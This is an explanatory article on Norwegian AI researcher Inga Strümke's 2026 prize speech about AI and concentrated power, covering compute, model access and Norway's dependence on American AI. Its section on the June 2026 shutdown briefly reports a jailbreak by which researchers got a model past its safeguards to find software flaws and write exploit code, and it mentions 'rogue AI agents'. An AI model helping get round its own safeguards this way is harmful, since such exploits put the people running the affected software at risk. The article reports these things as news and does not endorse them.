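# Inga Strümke on big tech, the concentration of power and who controls AI

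## Who is Inga Strümke, and what is her claim about power over AI?

Inga Strümke (born 1989) is a Norwegian physicist who researches artificial intelligence at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Norwegians know her mainly from her popular introduction to AI, *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think", 2023), or from television and newspapers. On 22 October 2026 she received the Akademikerprisen, an award from Akademikerne, a Norwegian federation of graduates' unions. In her acceptance speech, she argued that AI helps concentrate power and capital, and that people should fear the system in which AI operates rather than the technology itself.

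### From particle physics to explaining AI

Strümke grew up in Narvik, in northern Norway, and took a master's degree in theoretical physics at NTNU and then a doctorate in particle physics at the University of Bergen, according to SAP Press' *Inga Strümke*, a short biography from the publisher of her book in English. Her 2019 doctoral thesis was about using machine learning to search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Candidate theories have many free parameters, so physicists have to scan enormous numbers of combinations for the few that agree with measurement, and machine learning can speed up the search. She had also worked in IT security and in petrophysics, the study of rock and the fluids in it. After the doctorate she became a manager for machine learning and responsible use of AI at the consulting firm PwC, according to Oslo Big Data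 Day's *Inga Strümke*, a speaker's profile from those years.

Strümke's field at NTNU is explainable AI, the study of why trained systems give the answers they do. A neural network that distinguishes huskies from wolves uses a great many numbers, none of them labelled "ears" or "snout". Strümke's book retells a case in which a model misclassified a husky as a wolf because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Explanation methods are meant to catch this kind of mistake. Several papers on her NTNU publication list, *Inga Strumke*, deal with Shapley values, a tool from game theory. The researcher treats each piece of input as a player on a team and calculates how much the prediction changes when that piece joins the others. Averaging this change over every order in which the pieces could join gives that piece's share of the credit. Other papers apply explanation methods to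 chess programs and to models for the early detection of cerebral palsy.

This work gives her a professional interest in access to AI models. An outsider can test a closed model by sending it questions, but many explanation methods require access to the model's internals. When news of the prize came out on 1 October 2026, Strümke said that most cutting-edge AI research is behind closed doors (Rognsvåg, 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*). She said the public mainly learns what the companies choose to communicate, or what former employees say when they warn of an existential threat. She wants independent researchers to supply knowledge that the people who profit from the technology do not control.

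The publishing house Kagge asked Strümke to write the book, and she spent six months writing it and three more going back and forth with the publisher, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *The danger of AI is that it's so good* (2024), an interview with her. By the spring of 2024 it had spent a year on the Norwegian bestseller list. It won the Brage Prize, a leading Norwegian literary award, for nonfiction. The Research Council of Norway gave Strümke its science communication award for 2023, and she was the first NTNU researcher to receive it, according to NTNU's *Communicator of the year*. The English edition came out in January 2026. By then the book had sold more than 75,000 copies in Europe, according to the publisher's count in Newswire's *Award-Winning European Bestseller Machines That Think by Inga Strümke*.

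### The speech of October 2026

The Akademikerprisen, worth 200,000 kroner, goes to people who have distinguished themselves in research, communicating knowledge or work for academic freedom. The jury wanted to honour independent work on AI at a time when, in its view, the technology is far ahead of regulation and commercial companies have large resources. Akademikerne published Strümke's text on 27 October in *Inga Strümke*, a report on the ceremony.

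She began by saying that disruptive events expose hidden assumptions. During the pandemic, she said, Norwegians found out how much schools matter as places to meet other people, and how many foreign workers the country had never really taken into its system. She thinks the arrival of AI as a consumer product is now exposing the unspoken assumptions of democracy, such as a shared picture of the world and a single public debate. She then said, in a line she says she keeps repeating, "it is not the technology that is frightening, but the system it operates in". She said that AI helps concentrate power and capital, and that it shapes society in ways she doubts a majority would have chosen. She added that Norway has no influence on any part of AI's global development.

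Strümke did not define "the system", but the rest of her speech suggests she means nearly everything around the technology, including public debate, the economy, jobs, the political climate and energy. She also warned against ever closer ties between large technology companies and governments. A claim that broad is hard to test. It is easier to work with the narrower claim that the same models would do less harm under different owners, incentives or rules.

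The narrower version fits things she had said before. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained*, she called it meaningless to talk about trusting a mechanical process, since people trust players and machines do not yet count as players. Someone who takes that view will naturally ask who is running the machine. She makes a similar point in her book, where she writes that machines defeat humans at games because researchers like herself work hard to build machines that can.

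Just before the line about the system, Strümke said that people have now made a technology that is native to the digital world, and that it is probably only a matter of time before humans are no longer masters of that world. This worry is in tension with her line about the system, because it concerns what the machines can do, whoever owns them. A public agency that lost control of its AI would be no better off than a company that did. Perhaps she thinks that competition and profit will make this happen sooner, which would make the two remarks compatible, but she did not spell that out.

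### Frontier models, weights and compute

In the speech, Strümke also defined frontier models as the most advanced AI models in existence. Her example was some 700 manuscripts in mathematics and theoretical physics that the American company OpenAI had released on 6 October. The manuscripts were the work of models that nobody outside OpenAI can use.

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the model, called weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the calculation and, after each batch, adjust every weight slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. They are files that someone can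 copy, steal, publish or lock away, and whoever has them can run the model.

But developers need compute, the chips and data centres behind AI, both to train a model and to run it. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering a question with the finished model takes far less compute, but still more than most people have at home. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory.

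A company that holds both the weights and the compute can sell answers without handing over the model. The model runs in the company's data centre, where customers send their questions, and they receive only the answers. The company therefore decides who may have an account, what it costs, which requests to refuse and when to withdraw an old version. It can also decide not to offer a model at all, as OpenAI did with the models behind the manuscripts.

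Some developers instead publish their models' weights, making them open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and adapt such a model, even if the training data and code stay secret. The developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so it can no longer cut users off. It still keeps a good deal of influence. Users need their own or rented compute, and they depend on someone else to pay for training the next model and to publish its weights.

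Governments can also control users' access to a company's models. In *Da språkmodellen ble et våpen*, a Norwegian commentary from July, Buvarp (2026) described something like a licence system for the strongest models that had emerged within two weeks. Buvarp feared it could end up determining who gets to think with the best machines. If that is right, those who hold the weights and compute control access only as far as the state allows.

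### How power became a theme

Strümke did not focus mainly on power at first. According to the profile from her PwC years, she told audiences they should worry about how people share and use data and apply their ethics, rather than about a future AI going rogue and taking over the world. Her first newspaper pieces on AI, from 2020, were about algorithms that discriminate.

Strümke addressed commercial incentives soon afterwards in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021), which starts from a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it may make the product perform worse. When the developer reports the problem, management may respond with indifference or even threaten to find a replacement. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants to make a profit and survive in the market, and the developer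 mainly wants to keep the job. Companies face a similar dilemma, because one that takes on the ethical burden alone may lose ground to its competitors.

Strümke and her co-authors propose making AI development a licensed profession, modelled on medicine. If every developer has to follow the same professional code, a company gains little by replacing one who refuses, since the replacement would have to refuse too. They observe that "Big Tech" builds the overwhelming majority of the AI systems in use, and mention in passing a "power imbalance between users and providers". But their argument depends on neither point, because developers would face the same dilemma in a market of a hundred small firms, and the remedy is aimed at the employee. They offer a theory of why firms behave badly, but write hardly anything about what follows when there are only a few companies.

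In 2022, Strümke focused mainly on the individual user. The headline of *Lørdagsintervjuet* (2022), an interview in the Norwegian newspaper Vårt Land on 27 August, presented her as worried that AI hinders independent choices. That same year, she and Martin Strand published a piece about "big tech" becoming best at privacy. Her 2023 book, *Machines That Think*, has a wider range, from early chess-playing machines to language models. The publisher's list of subjects includes ethics, bias, regulation, sustainability and data protection, but not concentration of power. The book may still discuss it, but the publisher would probably have listed it if it were a main theme.

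In 2024, Strümke began to connect her worry about choice with her worry about companies. She told Norwegian SciTech News that AI was a strong commercial force and that recommendation services know their users so well that resisting them is impossible, which she considered worse than coercion. She explained that the services can do this because they collect data with a consent that nearly everyone has clicked through. Her remark that influencing an election no longer takes a large organisation, only enough computers, was also about power, although she was still undecided whether the phenomenon was completely new. The titles of her newspaper pieces had a similar theme. They included "Allmenningen er en digital koloni" ("The commons is a digital colony"), written with Mats Johannessen Hoel in 2024, and "Det kan være god butikk å fire på demokratiske prinsipper" ("It can be good business to give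 way on democratic principles") in 2025. Editors often write such titles, so they are better evidence of what she chose to write about than of her exact views.

By 2026 she also rated AI's abilities more highly. In July, *Inga Strümke* (Trong-Johansen, 2026), an interview for the technology news site Digi.no, reported her view that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are far better than most master's students. Speaking about the English edition of her book to ASUG, an association of companies that use SAP business software, she advised people to plan as if machines will outperform humans at every task, and then to ask whether they should. She called the behaviour of rogue AI agents disconcerting, and embarrassing for the companies behind them. These views differ considerably from those in the PwC profile. The October speech, which warned about concentrated capital and humans losing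 mastery of the digital world, takes both changes further. Strümke has not said publicly what caused them. One plausible reason is that the strongest models became more capable and less open to outside researchers over the same few years.

Strümke has discussed power in newspaper pieces, interviews, speeches, and open letters she signed with others, and her popular book at most touches on it. She has not written a systematic treatise on the subject. She does not give "power" and "the system" fixed definitions, and she often makes a large claim in one or two sentences, as speakers do on stage. People who sign an open letter agree to its main demand, but not necessarily to every reason it gives. Her critics are not always arguing about power either. In *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver*, a reply published in August, Ruud (2026), the head of the AI company PowerAI, accuses her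 of exaggerating how unreliable language models are.

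## Why would AI concentrate power in a few companies?

In her prize speech, Strümke said in half a sentence that AI helps concentrate power and capital, but did not explain how. Testing the claim requires adding the missing steps, so the full argument is partly hers and partly other people's.

| Step in the argument | Whose is it? |
|---|---|
| Building frontier AI takes resources that only a few companies have | Other people's |
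| Those companies decide what the models are for and who may use them, under commercial pressure | Partly Strümke's: she has written about the commercial pressure, and she notes that OpenAI keeps some models to itself |
| Use of the models brings the companies more capital and influence | Strümke's, as an observation without a mechanism |
| The result is a society that most people would not have chosen | Strümke's, as a doubt |

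### Who can afford to build it

The AI Now Institute, an American research institute that is very critical of the technology industry, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI favors companies that already have large resources. Around 2012 it became clear that developers could greatly improve AI models just by applying more data and compute to existing algorithms. Companies that already had plenty of both, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, started with an advantage and hired the people who could use it. In 2025 the institute counted six key players: those three, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

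This backing ties the younger companies to the older ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power over the internet, known as cloud services. A developer without its own data centres gets cheap computing from one of them in return for promising to keep buying it and perhaps to share its revenue. According to the AI Now Institute, in early 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than a billion dollars a year for its services. Some of the money Microsoft had invested came back as sales.

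Most universities and many states can't afford these sums. Meta alone planned to spend up to 65 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen* (Kristjánsson, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of the Norwegian parliament for the left-wing party Rødt, reports that Goldman Sachs estimated total AI investment for 2026 at close to 10,000 billion kroner, or very roughly a trillion dollars. That total doesn't show how many companies share the investment. The institute's contracts are better evidence of concentration because they show which developers have to rent from which cloud companies, although they don't show what share of the world's AI chips each company owns.

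In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Cecilia Rikap, who has written a book about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, says people overlook the roots of corporate power because they either marvel at what AI agents can do or fixate on founders like Musk. Her view is close to Strümke's point about fearing the system rather than the technology, but Rikap is more specific about which companies she means.

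### Who decides what it is for

The German edition of Strümke's book opens with a foreword (*Geleitwort*) by Dalen, IBM's managing director for AI in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In her own preface, Strümke writes that the public has to take part in the debate if AI is to follow European values instead of "commercially driven interests in other parts of the world".

European companies have commercial interests too, as one of Strümke's examples shows. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a journalist asked Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes, whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The press quoted him as saying it should save the person in the car. Strümke objects that a large company settled a hard ethical question before the public had discussed it. She finds the answer commercially unsurprising, since few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them. Mercedes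 said a few days later that the press had misquoted von Hugo, so the case is weak evidence of what the company had decided, but it still illustrates the incentive to put the driver, who is a customer, ahead of a pedestrian.

In a chapter on the industrial revolutions, Strümke writes that mechanical looms replaced workers because people decided to use them. She argues more generally that, under the present economic model, a technology that produces growth usually ends up in use, so its effect on society is an economic and political question. She would like machines to free people to look after each other and develop themselves, but she doubts that an economy driven by growth will use them that way.

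Neither this explanation nor the developer's dilemma in her 2021 paper depends on how many companies there are. A thousand small AI firms would also chase growth. She is making two criticisms, one of the profit motive and one of concentration, and they call for different remedies, since breaking up the largest companies would do little about the profit motive.

Governments have also steered AI through funding. In the German edition, Strümke describes how DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for ambitious AI projects in the 1960s with hardly any conditions. After 1969 it had to support research with military uses, and the money moved towards projects such as autonomous tanks. Japan's authorities put 400 million dollars into AI between 1982 and 1990. Funders influence what researchers build, and today companies fund most frontier AI work.

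### The manuscripts of 6 October

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts is a good example of a company controlling access. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven.

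On 22 October, Strümke told her audience that nobody had confirmed the proofs, and that they might rely too heavily on other mathematicians' work or merely combine information that was already available. But about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

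A correct proof can still rely on borrowed ideas, so computer checks do not settle her question about originality. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard tasks. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, which is some evidence of originality.

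Strümke mentioned only in passing that nobody outside OpenAI could use the models. Her main question was whether knowledge is valuable because people can use it, or only because people have it in their heads. Her remark about access would hold even if every proof were wrong. OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and it kept the model. Mathematicians can check the published proofs, but they cannot give the model a problem of their own or study how it failed on the other 3,600 or so. This lack of access matters much more if the model solves problems that experts could not than if it produces nonsense.

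### How use brings in money and influence

Strümke does not explain how AI concentrates capital, but the AI Now Institute suggests two ways. The simpler one is that every chatbot answer uses computing power, and much of the money paid for it goes to cloud companies. They gain from growing demand even when the developers renting from them lose money.

The other way is through existing customers. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, which a US federal court ruled an illegal monopoly in 2024. Microsoft can sell its Copilot assistant to businesses that already use its software, and Meta can use AI to make and test advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. If good models become cheap and similar, most of the profit may go to the companies that already reach the customers. Investors seemed to expect this in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek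 had released a strong and apparently cheap model. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 percent, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's share prices reflect investors' expectations and don't show who ended up with the profits.

Strümke warned about closer ties between technology companies and governments and called for independent research, according to Akademikerne. A government that relies on a company for essential services may hesitate to regulate it or to fund research that embarrasses it. The AI Now Institute accuses the companies of using subsidies and public contracts, often military ones, to reduce their risk. It also thinks the industry uses the rivalry between the US and China to win state support and avoid scrutiny.

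Governments can pressure companies too. In April 2025, CNN reported that an angry President Trump had phoned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, after learning that Amazon was considering showing customers what his tariffs added to prices. The licence-like system for strong models that Buvarp described in July 2026 also gives a government power over the companies. Closer ties may therefore concentrate power in an alliance of state and company, and it is not obvious which would be in charge.

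### Rivals, China and the lenders

The companies at the frontier compete fiercely, which is a good reason to doubt that they control very much. If customers can move to another laboratory, no single company can dictate prices or terms of access, and competition may erode their profits. This weakens the steps about access and capital, but it weakens the step about resources much less, because rival laboratories may rent from the same few cloud companies.

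Competition also makes the commercial pressure worse. *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI development had to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, told its reporters, Kræmer and Rønning, that nobody can expect companies in such an intense race to regulate themselves, and called for state regulation. Kristjánsson went further and argued that the companies cannot slow down, because the investment bubble would burst. That seems too strong, since a company can pause for a while and still stay in the race. The executives may also want a truce that protects their lead, but if they mean what they say, even they do not feel free to choose the pace. Strümke's word "system" describes that situation better than the idea that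 a few companies are in full control.

Chinese developers mainly cast doubt on the claim that only a few companies have the resources. In January 2025, DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's latest model with a fraction of the compute. The AI Now Institute replies that the saving applied to the final training run, and that models that reason at length still need a lot of compute to answer questions. It also repeats a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on an OpenAI model's answers, which would mean the cheap model depended on an expensive one. Lower costs may also increase use so much that total spending rises, an effect economists call Jevons paradox.

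These replies have some merit, but Chinese developers have kept up since then. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that their best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models that month. That makes it hard to maintain that a handful of American companies have no close competitors. However, a few large Chinese companies and a few large American ones are still a small group.

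The companies also depend on outside funding. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI had lost 5 billion dollars by early 2025 while investors valued it at 300 billion, and Anthropic had used up 5.6 billion at a valuation of 61.5 billion. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, was deep in debt and got almost all its business from large technology companies such as Microsoft. Companies in this position have to keep their investors, lenders and biggest customers happy. The losses weaken the claim that AI is already making its developers rich, and the need for funding gives some of the power to those who provide it.

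A collapse in AI funding could quickly reduce the power of the companies that dominate the field, or it could leave even fewer companies in control. Strümke's book describes the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when disappointment spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and many researchers had to leave the field. She compares them with British railway shares in the 1840s and the dotcom bubble. A crash today might work differently because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large incomes from other businesses. They could survive losses that would ruin a start-up, and perhaps buy its assets.

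### Would a majority have chosen this?

One could object to Strümke's doubt that people choose to use AI every day. As she told Norwegian SciTech News in 2024, ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and nobody forced them to sign up. She also said she could not think of any field where AI would not be useful.

But choosing a service is different from choosing what happens when everyone uses it. Someone may enjoy a personalised news feed and still wish that the whole country followed the same news. No individual can bring that about by deleting an app, so the number of users neither refutes nor supports Strümke's doubt. This is the hardest step in her argument to test, because she offers no survey evidence and does not describe the society that people would have chosen instead.

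### Friction and persuasion

In her most original argument in the speech, Strümke said that democracy has relied on what she calls friction, meaning that some actions require time, skill or labour. This made it reasonable to assume that people shared a picture of the world and a single public debate. Now, she said, everyone can live with the description of reality they like best, and there are hundreds of thousands of debates, too many for anyone to follow as a whole.

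Suppose a campaign worker can have 20 conversations with voters in a day. A million conversations then take 50,000 working days, so the campaign has to recruit many people who believe in the cause or at least accept the pay. Some will refuse to spread an obvious lie, and some will talk to journalists. A language model can hold the same conversations without recruiting anyone, so the campaign avoids both the cost of the workers and the risk that they will refuse or go to the press.

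Propaganda can do damage without convincing anyone. In the 2024 interview, Strümke described a Russian strategy of bombarding people with conflicting information until they get tired and give up. This used to take many writers, but a model can now produce the text in almost any quantity.

However, cheap persuasion does not automatically concentrate power. Reaching many people used to require newspapers, printers and staff, which favoured those who could afford them. Now a small organisation with a good model can reach people it never could have. Strümke's two arguments fit together only if the same few companies also control the strongest models or the feeds that determine what people see.

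She also said research shows that language models are better than humans at persuading people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), partly supports this. In their experiment, 900 people in the United States debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants agreed with a proposition before and after the debate. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents without the personal facts, but with them it was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness.

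The human opponents were ordinary participants rather than trained campaigners, and the researchers measured opinions right after a short debate, so the effect may fade. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models of 2026. The result fits Strümke's worry about data collection particularly well, because GPT-4 gained its clear advantage from a handful of personal facts, and the large platforms know much more than that about their users.

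## How far does Norway depend on American AI, and can it influence its development?

In her prize speech, Strümke stressed that Norway influences no part of global AI development, though she was not ruling out that it could. According to Akademikerne, she also said that the country has to steer itself in the direction it wants as well as protect itself. So she thinks Norway could gain influence, but she did not say how, except that a few research institutions here and there would not be enough.

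Nobody in Norway decides what the next frontier model can do or who gets to use it, which is probably what Strümke meant by "no part". Taken literally, the phrase is too strong, because Norwegian researchers, including Strümke, publish work that developers anywhere can use, and the Norwegian state owns shares in the largest technology companies.

Influencing how companies build AI is different from being able to use AI without their permission. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. That gives the Dutch government some say over who can build AI, yet Dutch offices still use American software. Conversely, no supplier can switch off a downloaded Chinese model that a country runs on its own computers, but the country had no say in how the developer trained it. Strümke's sentence is about influence, but the Norwegian debate in 2026 was mostly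 about dependence.

### A dependence that grew gradually

Tekna (2026), a union for graduates in science and technology, told the Norwegian parliament in March that the country's ministries, agencies and municipalities base central functions on platforms and cloud services from a few global companies. Tekna thinks this happened gradually, because the services worked well, saved money and suited the skills people already had.

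Each product also makes it harder to leave the others. *Digital sovereignty and freedom*, a December 2025 opinion piece by the NTNU academics Røyrvik and Monteiro, describes how Microsoft's office programs, email servers, cloud and AI assistant reinforce one another. A municipality that wants to replace the assistant has to replace much of the rest too. Røyrvik and Monteiro are campaigning for a change of course and write about "techno oligarchs", but their account of lock-in is ordinary economics. They point to the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has begun moving 30,000 government computers from Microsoft's programs to free ones.

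Norwegian ownership would not remove every risk. The Norwegian state is the majority owner of Telenor, the country's largest telephone company, but a faulty update still knocked out Telenor's core network for a couple of hours in October 2026. Trains stopped, and at times people could not reach the emergency services, as Berrefjord (2026) recalls in *Teknologi-stacken er det nye maktkartet*. National ownership does, however, make it harder for a foreign government to order a supplier to stop.

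### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack. Three days later, the US government placed both under export control. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

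The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

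The government cited national security without giving details. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several security holes in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same holes and produced the same demonstration in its tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check the claim.

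On 26 June the American government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Norwegian users got back a slightly different product, on terms that an American company had worked out with the American government. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American companies, according to Digi.no's *USA fjerner Anthropics KI-begrensninger* (2026), although Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to international partners.

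This was a mild test for Norway. The models were three days old when they disappeared, so hardly anyone can have built an essential service on them, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. *KI-stansen fra USA vekker suverenitetsdebatt* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Hans Christian Holte, the director of KI Norge, a state body for AI, still said the episode showed that Norway is vulnerable. He was right that Norway can lose access, but the loss of a model that hospitals or tax offices had relied on for years would be much better evidence of the likely damage.

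Strümke does not appear to have commented publicly on the shutdown, but she was already taking part in the wider debate. Tekna's developer network had invited her to an event that spring called *How do we save sovereignty in a digital age?* In the announcement, Tekna asked who could turn off people's access to their own data and services.

### Who had the power in June?

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in open conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop working with the company, the Pentagon called Anthropic a national security risk, and Anthropic sued the administration, according to Digi.no's *Trump-administrasjonen blokkerer Anthropic-tilgang for resten av verden*.

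Simen Bakke, a security adviser in the Norwegian police's IT service, thinks the June order may have continued this conflict. In *Forbrukerteknologi har blitt sikkerhetspolitikk* (2026), he adds that the US may also have wanted to keep its most advanced models from foreigners. If Anthropic's tests are right, his suspicion is reasonable, because the flaw was a weak reason for such a drastic step. But the government lifted the controls fairly quickly once Anthropic had a new filter, and Anthropic first called the order a misunderstanding.

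Whatever the motive, a state cut off access. This supports the worry about dependence, but it doesn't fit well with an account in which big technology companies hold the power. Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world, but it withdrew them within hours of receiving a letter it objected to.

Still, concentration made the order easy to enforce. Anthropic controlled all access to the two models, so the government only had to write to one company. If the models had been open-weight, an order would have come too late, because others could already have downloaded them. A government that wants to control AI may therefore find it easier to deal with a few large companies.

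As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government expanded access to new models before their release, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute for government research. This looks like the close ties between companies and governments that Strümke warned against in her speech. One can also see it as a government finally getting the means to check what a powerful company is doing. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

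It makes little immediate difference to a Norwegian user whether a company or a government has cut off access, but what Norway should do about it depends heavily on which one did. A good contract can protect a customer if Anthropic changes its prices or decides to end the service, but it can't prevent the US Commerce Department from blocking access.

### Building at home or preparing to switch

In a 2026 text published by the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, the government describes digital sovereignty as room for action, meaning the ability to act independently and strategically even when the country depends on others. By this definition, Norway can use American models and still be sovereign, as long as it has alternatives it can switch to.

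Geir Arne Olsen argues for much the same thing in Digi.no's *Tre krav kan gi Norge større kontroll over KI* (2026). He thinks Norway doesn't have to choose between using American technology uncritically and building everything at home, and that cutting out American technology would be expensive and unwise. He wants "digital emergency exits". Before an organisation builds AI into a critical service, the service should work with more than one supplier or model, and the organisation should control its own data, code and instructions to the model. It should also be able to document, audit and maintain the service. The advice is sensible, but Olsen doesn't say what the exits would cost. That is worth asking because he runs the Norwegian branch of the consultancy Netcompany, and consultancies sell this kind of design work.

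The main weakness of a plan to switch models is that the alternatives may also be American. In June, a well-prepared Norwegian agency could have moved from Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model or to GPT-5.5, both of which are American. If the next order covers every frontier model from the United States, the agency would need a European or Chinese model, or one that it already runs itself. It would have to test that backup on its own tasks beforehand, and keep testing it as the backup and the model it normally uses change. Moving the computers to Norway wouldn't necessarily help, because the June order applied to the user's nationality rather than the location of the data centre.

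Ishita Barua, a doctor and associate professor of AI at the University of Agder, is more ambitious. She told Eliassen (2026), in *Norge i kappløp mot USA og Kina*, that Europe's greatest strength is capital, which it has not dared to use. She thinks investors tolerate too few failures and Europe is bad at turning research into products. Her proposals include a Norwegian version of DARPA and spending at least 3 percent of GDP on research and development. She also heads the start-up Engram, and founders like her stand to gain if investors take more risk.

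Barua wants Europe to build on its own strengths and does not propose a Norwegian competitor to Fable 5. She calls it completely unrealistic to compete with the US and China while pursuing the same goals. She considers strict regulation one of Europe's strengths, since customers pay Amazon extra for services from data centres in Europe. This shows that people will pay for security, though here the money goes to an American company. Her plan might give Norway more influence in ten or twenty years by creating companies that others need, but it would not have helped anyone in June.

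The government's call for advice on a new AI strategy drew 216 submissions by December, some of which addressed this problem. A working group at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet) wrote that Norway probably cannot develop its own frontier models in the short term, as Rognsvåg (2026) reports in *216 innspill til ny KI-strategi*. The group wants Norway to test and adapt foreign models, learn to run critical AI systems itself, and make agreements that secure access to the models. After June, such agreements would be worth little unless they included the American government. The consulting firm Accenture, which also makes its money by helping organisations adopt technology, wrote that Norway's problem is mainly scaling rather than technology. That may be true of productivity, but it does not address whether Norway can keep its access to foreign models.

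Berrefjord, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, suggests giving up full sovereignty as a goal. Norway will not produce advanced chips, create giant cloud companies or build a complete AI industry from scratch, she writes. She separates sovereignty, the right to say yes or no, from autonomy, the ability to live with the consequences of the answer. Autonomy is a better goal for dealing with dependence. It doesn't give Norway more influence over how others build AI, except that a country that can manage without a product can bargain over it more effectively.

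### Models, computers and expertise

Norwegian institutions make language models, but these don't replace a frontier model. The University of Oslo's NorMistral models, for example, have 7 and 11 billion weights, while Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion. The Norwegian models are still useful because they handle the language well and researchers can examine them freely. Some of the NorMistral models were made by training a French open-weight model further on Norwegian text, so Norway's model-building depends partly on foreign companies continuing to publish weights.

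The gap in compute is just as large. Researchers from every field share Olivia, the national supercomputer that opened in 2025. It has 304 Nvidia chips for AI, while frontier developers train with many thousands. The public sector has more to build on for ordinary cloud services. Members of four parties pointed out in a committee report from Stortinget that Norsk helsenett, which runs the health service's network, and the University of Oslo have built their own clouds. According to the same report, external reviewers advised the state against going ahead with a closed government cloud.

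Even a much larger Norwegian supercomputer would probably use American chips. Ellen Strålberg of Teknologirådet, which advises the Norwegian parliament on technology, warned in August that the large AI computing centres planned in Europe could become dependent on the US (Mehammer, 2026, *Europas KI-gigafabrikker kan bli avhengige av USA*). A buyer who already has the chips is safer than one who rents a model, because the chips keep working after an export ban, but replacing them would be a problem.

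Expertise may be a cheaper way for Norway to gain influence. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had several outside groups attack its safeguards, including the US government and the British government's AI Security Institute. This let the institute find faults before the release, giving it a small but real influence on a frontier model. Norway has researchers who study how models fail, including Strümke, and OsloMet has proposed Norwegian testing. But testers need developers' permission, and despite the institute's role, British users lost Fable 5 on 12 June along with everyone else.

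### Electricity

AI needs a lot of electricity, and Norway produces around 155 terawatt-hours in a normal year, nearly all from water and wind. In July 2025, OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced plans for a data centre outside Narvik, Strümke's home town. The first stage was to draw 230 megawatts. If it ran constantly, it would use about 2 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1 percent of Norway's production. The companies aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, more than 300 times as many as in the Norwegian supercomputer Olivia.

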